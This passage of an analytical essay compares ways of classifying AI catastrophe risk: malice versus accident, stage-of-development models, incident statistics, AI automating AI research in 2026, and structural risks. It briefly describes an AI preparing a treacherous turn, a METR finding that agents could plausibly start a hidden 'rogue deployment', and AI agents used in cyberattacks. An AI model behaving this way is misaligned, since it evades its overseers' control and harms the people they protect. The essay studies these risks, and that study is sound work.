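Even if malicious AI is the worst kind, its importance also depends on how likely it is and what people can do about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 well-meaning projects each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while three malicious projects each have a 50 per cent chance of causing one that is twice as bad. If an accidental disaster counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × 1 = 4 from accidents and 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 from malice. With five malicious projects, the expected harm from malice would rise to 5, more than from accidents. The ranking depends on the number of malicious builders, which Pistono and Yampolskiy left open.

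Malice may not be twice as bad as an accident, either. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone by accident, a malicious one could hardly do worse, except by torturing people first. Pistono and Yampolskiy include torture among the possible aims of a malevolent AI, but they say human extinction is arguably worse for people because nobody could undo it. The difference in severity between malice and accident is probably larger for weaker systems, because an attacker can choose the most damaging target.

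If Yampolskiy is right to be pessimistic about defending against malicious AI, a funder might reasonably spend the money on preventing accidents instead. His remark about the law suggests that he wanted action before AI became widespread. A criminal law could allow the police to intervene before anyone launched a malicious system, and it might deter a company, though probably not a doomsday cult.

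He has a better case that malice is hard to defend against. Unlike a bug, an attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker sensibly conclude that a safety mechanism does not work unless it can withstand people trying to defeat it. However, an accident could also leave engineers facing an intelligent opponent, since an AI preparing a treacherous turn would look for gaps in its makers' defences even if those makers had only good intentions.

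The reply to sceptics works only against doubts about an AI's goals. Someone who doubts that anyone can build a superintelligence has the same reason to doubt that a criminal can. In Barrett and Baum's model, malice could help make the AI's goals unsafe, but a takeoff would still have to be possible and somebody would have to create a seed AI.

### The argument for accident

The opposing argument starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If so, greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI care about people. By Omohundro's argument, an AI with nearly any goal would try to survive and acquire resources, which could include ones that people need to live. Only a small range of goals would therefore be safe for a very powerful AI to pursue. Its builders could give it a goal outside that range without malice,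 and they might not get a second attempt.

On this view, well-meaning builders can also produce a dangerous AI, and they probably outnumber malicious ones and have more money. Yampolskiy's own cells on misaligned goals and self-improvement already allow for this. Pistono and Yampolskiy also concede that an AI does not have to be hostile to be harmful, and that being "neutral to our needs" is enough.

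A malicious builder would also face a technical problem. A dictator who wants a superintelligence to crush his enemies and keep him in power has to make it understand that aim, adopt it, and keep it while becoming much more capable. This is the alignment problem with a different goal. If he fails, the AI has no more reason to spare him than to spare his enemies, and the outcome is the same kind of accident that a well-meaning laboratory might cause. Pistono and Yampolskiy support their side with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. But the thesis implies only that such a mind is possible, and the dictator would still have to know how to make one.

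This reply works well for most of the people on their list, who want money or power and need an AI that obeys them, but poorly for a doomsday cult. A cult that wants everyone dead does not need to control its AI, and would be satisfied with many of the goals that a careful builder would try to avoid.

Malicious people might also let others do the hard work of making an AI obedient. If a company succeeds, a criminal can steal the AI, buy access to it or change its instructions. Many crimes also do not require a reliable tool. A fraudster can profit even if the AI fails with nine victims out of ten, though a hospital could not accept that failure rate.

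The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can make a powerful AI do what they want. If they cannot, it is dangerous whatever its builder intends, but if they can, the danger depends on whose wishes it carries out. Progress on alignment would reduce the danger from accidents but could make AI more useful to people who mean harm.

### The 2016 list of failures

The evidence about real systems concerns much smaller harms. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline lists 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016. They include the Soviet false alarm of 1983, a 2010 stock market crash caused by trading software, a factory robot killing a man, and a fatal accident with a self-driving car. Some are much less serious, such as a Go program losing one game.

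Nearly all the cases in the timeline look like accidents, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker deliberately left out hacking and other intentional causes. The timeline therefore cannot show that accidents are more common than malice. It also does not support their claim, in the same paper, that malice is worse. Including Microsoft's chatbot Tay is doubtful even under their own rule, because it became abusive on Twitter in 2016 after users deliberately fed it offensive material.

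Ten of the 16 cases date from 2015 and 2016, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw an exponential trend. They listed only the first example of each failure and admitted that a looser definition could extend the list almost without limit, so the trend partly depends on what they chose to include. They predicted that both accidental failures and premeditated attacks would become more frequent and severe as AI became more capable.

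### Attacks in late 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used AI agents that worked quickly and cheaply, searched exhaustively and learned from their failures. Only three weeks earlier, Martin had written that companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

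These attacks support Yampolskiy's concern about malice but not his emphasis on malicious design. The attackers used software that security testers had developed to find weaknesses, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In his table, this is closer to corrupting a safe system after deployment (cell b) than to creating an evil one (cell a).

The NCSC's account also gives reason to doubt that malice is especially hard to defend against, at least at present. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their activity was easy to detect, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. Many of these break-ins required both an attacker and a mistake by the defender, such as a forgotten key. A fault tree would join the two causes with an AND, but classifying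 such a break-in as either malice or accident would leave one of them out.

Japan had an even sharper rise. The Personal Information Protection Commission (2026), in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (roughly, "Recent Trends in Personal Data Leaks from Unauthorised Access"), counted 303 reports of such leaks in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, an increase from about 10 a day to about 52. There were 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

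The number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one online service that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, that attack would add more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. But the commission's figures leave out finance and telecommunications, so they miss some attacks.

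Nobody has measured how much of the increase was due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that people think AI helped with many of the breaches. Japan's national cyber office considered it possible that attackers had used AI to study their targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The commission's table has the opposite limitation to the 2016 timeline, because it covers only unauthorised access and so excludes purely accidental leaks.

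### Misuse and malfunction in one database

The AI Incident Database includes both malicious and accidental incidents. Members of the public and experts submit news reports, and the database combines reports of the same event into one entry. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses a language model to sort 1,600 of these incidents by cause and type of harm.

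An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 51 per cent of incidents as intentional. Malicious actors accounted for 35 per cent of all incidents, and safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems for 22 per cent. Among incidents reported in 2025, the share from malicious actors was 57 per cent. The initiative still puts the intentional share at about half on its current pages, and finds that it rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share due to AI's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period.

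These figures suggest that malice has become the more common cause of reported harm. But about three-quarters of the incidents with malicious actors in the earlier version, 329 of 426, involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, so the figures are weak evidence about which cause is more likely to produce a catastrophe. They also include many cases of people misusing ordinary products. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates "harm by design" from "AI misuse" and from attacks on AI systems. A count of intentional incidents combines all three, although Yampolskiy's main argument was about the first.

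Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm, because incidents vary widely in scale. A single scam can be an incident. So can a sharing feature that reportedly left more than 100,000 chatbot conversations open for anyone to find, which the AI Incident Database describes in its round-up for August to October 2025.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found a more serious example when they searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Two entries matched for 2024, each describing one case. Twelve matched for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few entries covered many users. Presumably nobody intended this harm, and a count of entries would greatly understate it.

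### What reporting does to the counts

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how many people use the technology, and how often each use causes harm. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) puts the rise in reports of malicious use since 2022 at eightfold. If, hypothetically, use of the relevant tools had grown sixteenfold and people reported harm as readily as before, each use would have become half as likely to cause harm.

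News outlets also favour sudden, dramatic events over slow or widely spread harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that incidents were most likely to be reported when the harm was highly visible or alarming. This helps explain why malicious exploitation was so prominent in recent years, while gradual harms such as emotional dependence were not. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about incidents, as *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) notes, and they may be the only ones who know that their product malfunctioned.

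Some biases lead the database to undercount malice. Victims of fraud may be too embarrassed to report it or may never learn that the fraudster used AI. On balance the database probably still exaggerates the share of malice, but nobody knows by how much.

The rise in that share is harder to dismiss. If journalists had always been twice as likely to report a malicious incident as a malfunction, the share would be too high every year, but the bias alone would not make it grow. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to study trends for this reason. But the bias could have changed if deepfakes became more newsworthy as they became more convincing.

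### What would settle the question

For everyday harms, better records could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would need to count malicious and accidental incidents above the same level of severity and estimate how many people were exposed to each. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. For example, researchers could ask how many companies using AI agents in 2027 lost customer data because an attacker misused an agent, and how many lost it because an agent malfunctioned. Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving an estimate if the evidence is too weak for even a rough one.

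Investigators would also have to establish causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that incident reports can make this possible, but that some reporting processes are still underdeveloped. In Japan, investigators could compare break-ins where they found traces of AI agents with those where they did not, to begin estimating how much AI had contributed. The law does not yet provide the necessary data. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union requires reports of some serious incidents but does not require authorities to publish them, and that California's rules cover only a handful of developers.

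Past incidents can't settle the question for a superintelligence, because nobody has built one. The most useful evidence would show whether developers can make increasingly capable systems pursue the intended goals, even when the systems could do otherwise unobserved. Repeated failures would strengthen the case that accident is the greater danger. Even if developers repeatedly succeeded, which would weaken that case, researchers would still need to find out how many of the people on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list could get such a system and would want to use it.

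## Does the stage of AI development decide the danger?

The balance between malice and accident may shift as AI becomes more capable. Turchin and Denkenberger claim more broadly that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI power. They conclude that safety work must be adapted to each level.

Turchin and Denkenberger left estimates of relative probability to later work, so their table can show only that a catastrophe is possible at a given level. It cannot show that one type dominates by being more likely or more damaging than the others.

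They estimate that danger peaks after the first self-improving AI appears and before AI gains global power. This estimate has a similar weakness. They cite Yampolskiy's view that AI failures will become more likely and more serious with time, and add that a ruling AI is unlikely to halt. They overlook the paperclip maximizer, which in their table does its harm after taking over. The estimate makes sense only if one dates a catastrophe from when people can no longer prevent it, rather than from when they die.

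### A product's life and a technology's growth

Turchin and Denkenberger treat Yampolskiy's division into pre-deployment and post-deployment as a coarser version of their own timing, but his division describes the stage of a single product, while their levels of power describe how far the technology as a whole has come. Every product goes through development and release, however powerful it is, and a company may have one system in testing and another in use on the same day. A chess program that someone starts writing next year will begin at pre-deployment, but the technology as a whole will not go back to the level of narrow AI.

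The two kinds of timing therefore help different people. A hospital deciding whether to inspect its software before installing it or monitor it afterwards needs to know when in the product's life a danger arises, which it can't learn from the world's level of AI power. A government deciding which dangers to prepare for over the next decade will find that level more useful than whether a danger arises before or after a product's release.

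An AI's power can be used to mark its stage of development only if AI develops along one main line, so that it is clear which of two systems is more advanced. People must also be able to recognise when an AI crosses the threshold of self-improvement. Turchin and Denkenberger take both assumptions from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and treat them as a baseline rather than a certainty.

### Where the dates came from

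Judging danger by stage of development also requires estimates of when each stage will arrive. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine learning researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers replied, about a fifth of those invited. On average, they gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 45 years, which is the source of the date 2061.

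The researchers also gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within nine years, or by 2025. Turchin and Denkenberger seem to have misread this when they wrote that around 10 per cent of researchers expected it as early as 2023. Every researcher could give a 10 per cent chance without any of them expecting it to happen.

The researchers' estimates also varied widely around the average. Those who had studied in Asia gave even odds that all tasks would be automated within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America gave even odds within 74. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about all occupations instead of all tasks, the estimate rose from 45 years to 122, although the two questions are logically similar.

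The survey's date for automating AI research was more relevant to Turchin and Denkenberger's seed AI, which has to be good at that job. Respondents did not expect even odds of automating it until 80 to 124 years after 2016, depending on where they had studied, which means 2096 at the earliest. Turchin and Denkenberger instead placed seed AI near human level, and so around 2061. Their date of 2100 for the singleton did not come from the survey, whose respondents were not asked about one. It also leaves 39 years for steps that they elsewhere expect to take between weeks and years. The respondents doubted that takeoff would be fast. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching human level.

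Other surveys gave earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds by 2040 to 2050, but for an easier standard, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviewed later forecasts. In a 2022 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060, almost unchanged since 2016. In a survey a year later, it was 2047, and the date for full automation of labour had moved from 2164 to 2116.

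By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power placed the arrival of general AI in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI laboratories expected it within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues warn that the wording of a question can still shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, so the trend towards earlier dates is better supported than any particular date.

### Seven days between rivals

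The stage model also depends on whether the first self-improving AI would have rivals close behind it. Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that about 100 teams would build such an AI within two years of each other, evenly spaced, which leaves 7.3 days between one team and the next. They thought this might be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive advantage, since it would have to test each new version of itself.

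If the teams succeed at random times within the two years, the average gap is still about seven days, but individual gaps vary widely. The chance that a gap is longer than *t* days is (1 − *t*/730)¹⁰⁰. The median gap is therefore about five days, and only about 1.5 per cent of gaps would be longer than 30 days.

The result changes greatly with the number of teams and the length of the period:

| Teams | Period | Gap if evenly spaced | Median gap if random |
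|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 years | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 | 2 years | 7.3 days | 5 days |
| 10 | 2 years | 73 days | 49 days |
| 100 | 10 years | 37 days | 25 days |
| 10 | 10 years | 1 year | 8 months |

Turchin and Denkenberger counted about ten main players (such as Google), around 100 smaller groups and probably thousands of individuals. If only the main players have a realistic chance, spacing them evenly over the two-year period leaves more than two months between them. They give no evidence for the two-year period, which affects the gap as much as the number of teams does.

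Whether the first AI can rule alone depends on the gap between the first two teams, and that gap also depends on how the finishing dates are distributed. If the dates follow a bell curve, and the first and last of 100 teams typically finish two years apart, consecutive teams in the middle would be less than four days apart. The first team would beat the second by about 52 days on average, because few teams finish so early.

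Turchin and Denkenberger also cite two historical races, for the telephone patent and for returning samples from the Moon, to show that rivals can finish within hours of each other. But people remember those races partly because they were so close. A better argument is that the first success may provoke rivals to launch systems that are not quite ready, which would shorten the gap.

Public data are too coarse to show how far apart the top laboratories were in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best scores on an index of AI ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the best score rose by 15 points a year (an illustrative rate), that range would represent more than five months of progress, so the scores could not reveal a one-week lead. Release dates are also a poor guide because companies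 have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

The seven-day estimate could therefore be right, but the public evidence is just as consistent with a lead of a few months. Even a short lead might be valuable if success greatly sped up the winner's research. At ten times the normal speed, the winner would do 70 days of ordinary work in seven days.

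### AI that does AI research

The leading AI models of late 2026 do not fit well on either side of the threshold. They are too general to be narrow AI, since they can write software, run experiments and assess arguments, but they are not young AI because they do not improve themselves without people. Turchin and Denkenberger came closest to describing them in a paragraph on "prosaic AI", the researcher Paul Christiano's term for AI made from existing techniques, mainly neural networks. They did not give prosaic AI a row in the table. They expected it to have limited ability to improve itself but thought it could still be dangerous, for instance as a weapon.

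These models already do much of the work of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to follow this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D"). Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

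Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. It used Claude to investigate how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model to grade the level of automation, so the company was using its own product to assess how much it relied on that product. Some tasks also matter much more than others, so leading a quarter of the work does not necessarily mean producing a quarter of the progress.

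METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also made an estimate after studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speedup. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check METR's conclusion.

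If it is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If AI accelerates only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, doubling the speed of discovery requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

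Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup, about twelvefold. A large acceleration can apparently begin while people are still choosing the goals and judging the results, a stage the table does not include.

AI's abilities have also grown too unevenly for "human-level" to describe a single stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must make a small AI training program run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the program run about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon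 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI can therefore be far above human level in one part of AI research and below it in another. The title of that METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it may become even harder to say which level AI has reached.

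### Is this seed AI?

Turchin and Denkenberger describe seed AI as the earliest stage of self-improvement, "probably assisted by human creators", with intelligence near human level. On a generous reading, this description fits Claude, which helps to build the next Claude under human supervision. But they also make seed AI the first stage of young AI, which must fight for its own survival, and an AI can do a company's research without fighting to survive.

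Whether an AI is improving itself depends on what counts as the "self". When Claude writes code for its successor, the Claude that wrote it does not become more capable. It might be more accurate to say that Anthropic, including its people and its AI, is improving its products. If any help from a machine counted, self-improvement would have begun when engineers first used computers to design better computers.

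A stricter test is whether the AI could continue to make substantial improvements if people stopped contributing. In one Anthropic experiment, a system came close to passing this test but did not. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the performance gap they could close between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours of work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

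By this stricter test, the AI of 2026 is not yet seed AI. Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic likewise wrote "We are not there yet" about full recursive self-improvement.

The threshold is also hard to recognise, even for those who set one in advance. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, read the same report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

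Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. By August, Anthropic had passed this threshold if collaboration with Claude counts, but not if only the work that Claude led counts. Full automation would be a clearer threshold, but waiting for it might be too late. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

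The stage model can hold even if its threshold is blurred. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. If so, research would go from almost no AI leadership to almost complete automation in about two years, which would still look fairly abrupt on a table that runs to 2100.

### Stages as an order of preparation

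The larger difficulty is that dangers from different rows of the table have arrived together. People were already using AI for cyberattacks in 2026, when METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. That resembles the hidden AI in the table, although no system was yet improving itself in Turchin and Denkenberger's sense. Different levels of AI are also in use at the same time, because criminals may use cheap models while a laboratory tests a much stronger one. The stage alone does not decide the danger, because an AI's power limits the harm it can do, but its goals, users and safeguards affect which harm it does.

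Defenders of the stage model can reply that it is still useful for planning, as long as the order in which the dangers begin is roughly right. For example, a government might protect hospitals from intelligent viruses before it worries about a war between superintelligences, even if the viruses remain dangerous at later stages.

But the dangers that begin first are not always the ones to prepare for first, because some precautions take longer. Suppose one danger is three years away and needs one year of work, while another is 15 years away and needs 20. Work on the first can wait two years, but work on the second should have started five years ago. Research on giving a superintelligence safe goals may be more like the second case. A planner therefore needs to know how long the precautions will take, as well as how much time is left, which the table indicates.

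This defence also makes the stage model harder to test, because if stages can overlap, last for weeks or years, or never occur, almost any course of events would fit it. There are no past catastrophes to check the model against, so the evidence would have to come from smaller incidents and near misses.

The claim that each level has its own dominant danger would look doubtful if the worst incidents kept the same mix of causes as AI went from assisting researchers to replacing them. It would also look doubtful if equally capable systems caused very different kinds of harm depending on who controlled them, because the table's columns would then predict the danger better than its rows. The claim about the peak would look doubtful if AI ran most of the research at several laboratories for ten years without any rise in serious incidents or near misses. A catastrophe before the first self-improving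 AI would be weaker evidence against that claim, because a later peak does not mean that the earlier risk is zero.

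## Is there danger from neither malice nor accident?

Companies can race at any stage of AI development without wanting to hurt anyone. If each cuts its safety testing only as much as it must to keep up, it may be hard to show that any of them has made a mistake. Sorting dangers into malice and error therefore seems to leave some out. The best-known version of this objection is in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019).

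The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that misuse and accidents are real dangers. They object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system behaves in an unintended way. Governments then choose remedies that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. The earlier causes often lie in what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions.

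The railways of 1914 are a historical example of danger from neither malice nor accident. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a world war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

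### Two governments that want to survive

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest AI example is nuclear deterrence, which works if each state can still retaliate after a surprise attack. AI might weaken deterrence by helping states track missiles and submarines that used to be safely hidden.

To use invented numbers, suppose a government puts its loss from a surprise attack at 100 and believes there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to launch one. If it waits, its expected loss is 100*p*. If it strikes first, it loses whatever the rival's surviving missiles can destroy. While those missiles are well hidden, that loss is also about 100, so striking first is never better than waiting. If AI can find most of them, the loss might fall to 30, and striking first becomes the better choice once *p* is above 0.3. Each government knows the other can do the same calculation, so each has reason to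 raise its estimate of *p*.

Neither government wants a war, and the AI does exactly what its makers built it to do. The war might not involve AI weapons. The decision to strike is "reasonable" only in the sense that it follows from wanting to survive, which does not excuse it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

They also argue that existing structures can cause what look like ordinary accidents. One example is the fatal Uber crash, which Turchin and Denkenberger had blamed on the driver and then on the software. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Better pedestrian recognition would not have helped, because engineers had switched the brake off. They had done this because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look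 bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

### What the earlier schemes already held

Yampolskiy came close to discussing this kind of danger only in his one-sentence remark about groups of safe AIs. His "environment" column listed alien signals and cosmic rays but not arms races or competitive markets, though these are also part of a system's surroundings.

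The objection applies much less to Turchin and Denkenberger, whose table has columns for interacting agents and for "rational" risk-taking. They explained the first column using the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. This is why they recommended society-wide measures, a year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

One of Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios was an automated economy that carries on without people or purpose. Market forces would act as a kind of superintelligence that no one had designed, and would gradually push people out. They compared this to ecology, where they thought a shrinking niche and strong competitors threaten a species more than predators do. They thought capitalism could in some sense pay people to build a system that excludes them, but that antimonopoly laws and welfare states restrained this tendency. They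 did not explain why those protections might fail.

Barrett and Baum's model has no branch for harm from interaction. They mention a race between projects only in passing, as a reason to launch an AI early. An analyst could add the race to their model without a new branch, as a shared cause that makes several of the six conditions more likely. Slow loss of control would be harder to add, because under their assumptions a world in which people lived comfortably but no longer decided anything would not count as a catastrophe.

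### A tree built on responsibility

Critch and Russell (2023) gave a more systematic answer in *TASRA*. They criticised Yampolskiy's table for assuming that the creators of an AI share one intention. When many systems built for different purposes interact, there may be no shared intention to classify.

Their own scheme is a decision tree, which they compare to a fault tree. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the endpoints must cover them too. They admit that this alone is worth little, because one could also sort risks exhaustively by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They chose questions that might show whom to hold accountable: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The tree has six endpoints:

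| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single institution is mainly responsible for the harmful technology |
| Bigger than expected | Effects spread further than the makers foresaw, as when hate speech generated to test a filter leaks online |
| Worse than expected | A product meant to help does harm, as when an email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions |
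| Wilful indifference | A company does not care enough about the harm to change a profitable product |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals adapt AI to do harm, for instance by loading a delivery drone with explosives |
| State weaponisation | A government uses AI as a weapon |

Structural risk belongs mostly to the first type. A real example, listed in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline, is the 2010 stock market crash, when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares. For Critch and Russell, the important point is that no one in particular was responsible for the combination of programs.

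The story "The Production Web" illustrates the extreme case. Companies buy software that automates their managers' work. The most automated companies make deals fastest and prefer to trade with others like themselves. Companies that insist on keeping people close because they cannot match the automated companies' prices. Eventually automated firms in construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another without any human input. Living standards rise at first, so few people object. But the firms pursue goals that their software learned by imitating business leaders, and these goals do not include keeping people alive. By the time the firms are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to switch them off easily.

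The story is fiction, and it works only if competition hurts every company that holds back and regulators fail to act while they still can. Critch and Russell therefore propose regulating algorithms the way governments regulate food and drugs. They also propose having an institution monitor how automated companies behave together, because auditing the companies one at a time would not reveal a closed loop between them.

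Critch and Russell describe the first type as a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive. This makes the tree complete, but it also means the type can include anything with no obvious culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash to show why structure matters, but the crash would probably go under another type because a single company was responsible. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts this kind of overlap and warns that a category for risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

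### Races, systemic risks and dimensions

Also in 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues grouped catastrophic AI risks under four sources, which Chin lists as malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. These correspond quite well to Yampolskiy's four causes. Malicious use is harm on purpose, organisational risks include mistakes, and a rogue AI acts independently. The AI race replaces Yampolskiy's environmental causes, such as cosmic rays. Naming a particular structure makes the category easier to apply, but not every structural risk is a race. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention monopoly, which could arise because AI favours companies that are already large.

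The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread use, according to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The category contains two subjects, effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

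Of these categories, malice and malfunction are causes, whereas "systemic" mainly describes how far a harm extends. Losing control of an AI counts as a malfunction, but losing autonomy to AIs that work properly would be systemic. An arms race has no separate heading. That may not show much about how seriously the experts take one, because Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed this edition to risks from the most capable AI. They also left out privacy and environmental damage for this reason, though the 2025 edition had covered both.

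Chin has no separate category for structural harm and instead describes it using several of his seven dimensions. He classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, meaning that small disruptions can amplify one another and become large ones. A war that grows out of an AI race is also unintentional and non-linear, but it is a second-order harm because it comes from how countries react to AI rather than from anything an AI does. It also partly harms people who had no part in the race. The dimensions separate two dangers that Critch and Russell's first type would probably combine, but they are not easy to apply. For example, Chin leaves open in his discussion whether a gradual loss of control requires AI to be competent, but says in his summary table that it does.

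### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a catastrophe with no malicious actor. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot completely neglect people's interests. AI could end this dependence without anyone deciding that it should.

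They draw a comparison with states that live on oil revenue. A government that does not depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did most of the policing, many more governments would be in that position. Aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if every AI faithfully followed its owner's instructions.

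Kulveit and colleagues also try to explain why the usual protections might fail, which Turchin and Denkenberger had not done. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty but moves the danger from the economy to politics, because citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their work. In a milder outcome, people stay rich but lose influence. In the worst, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

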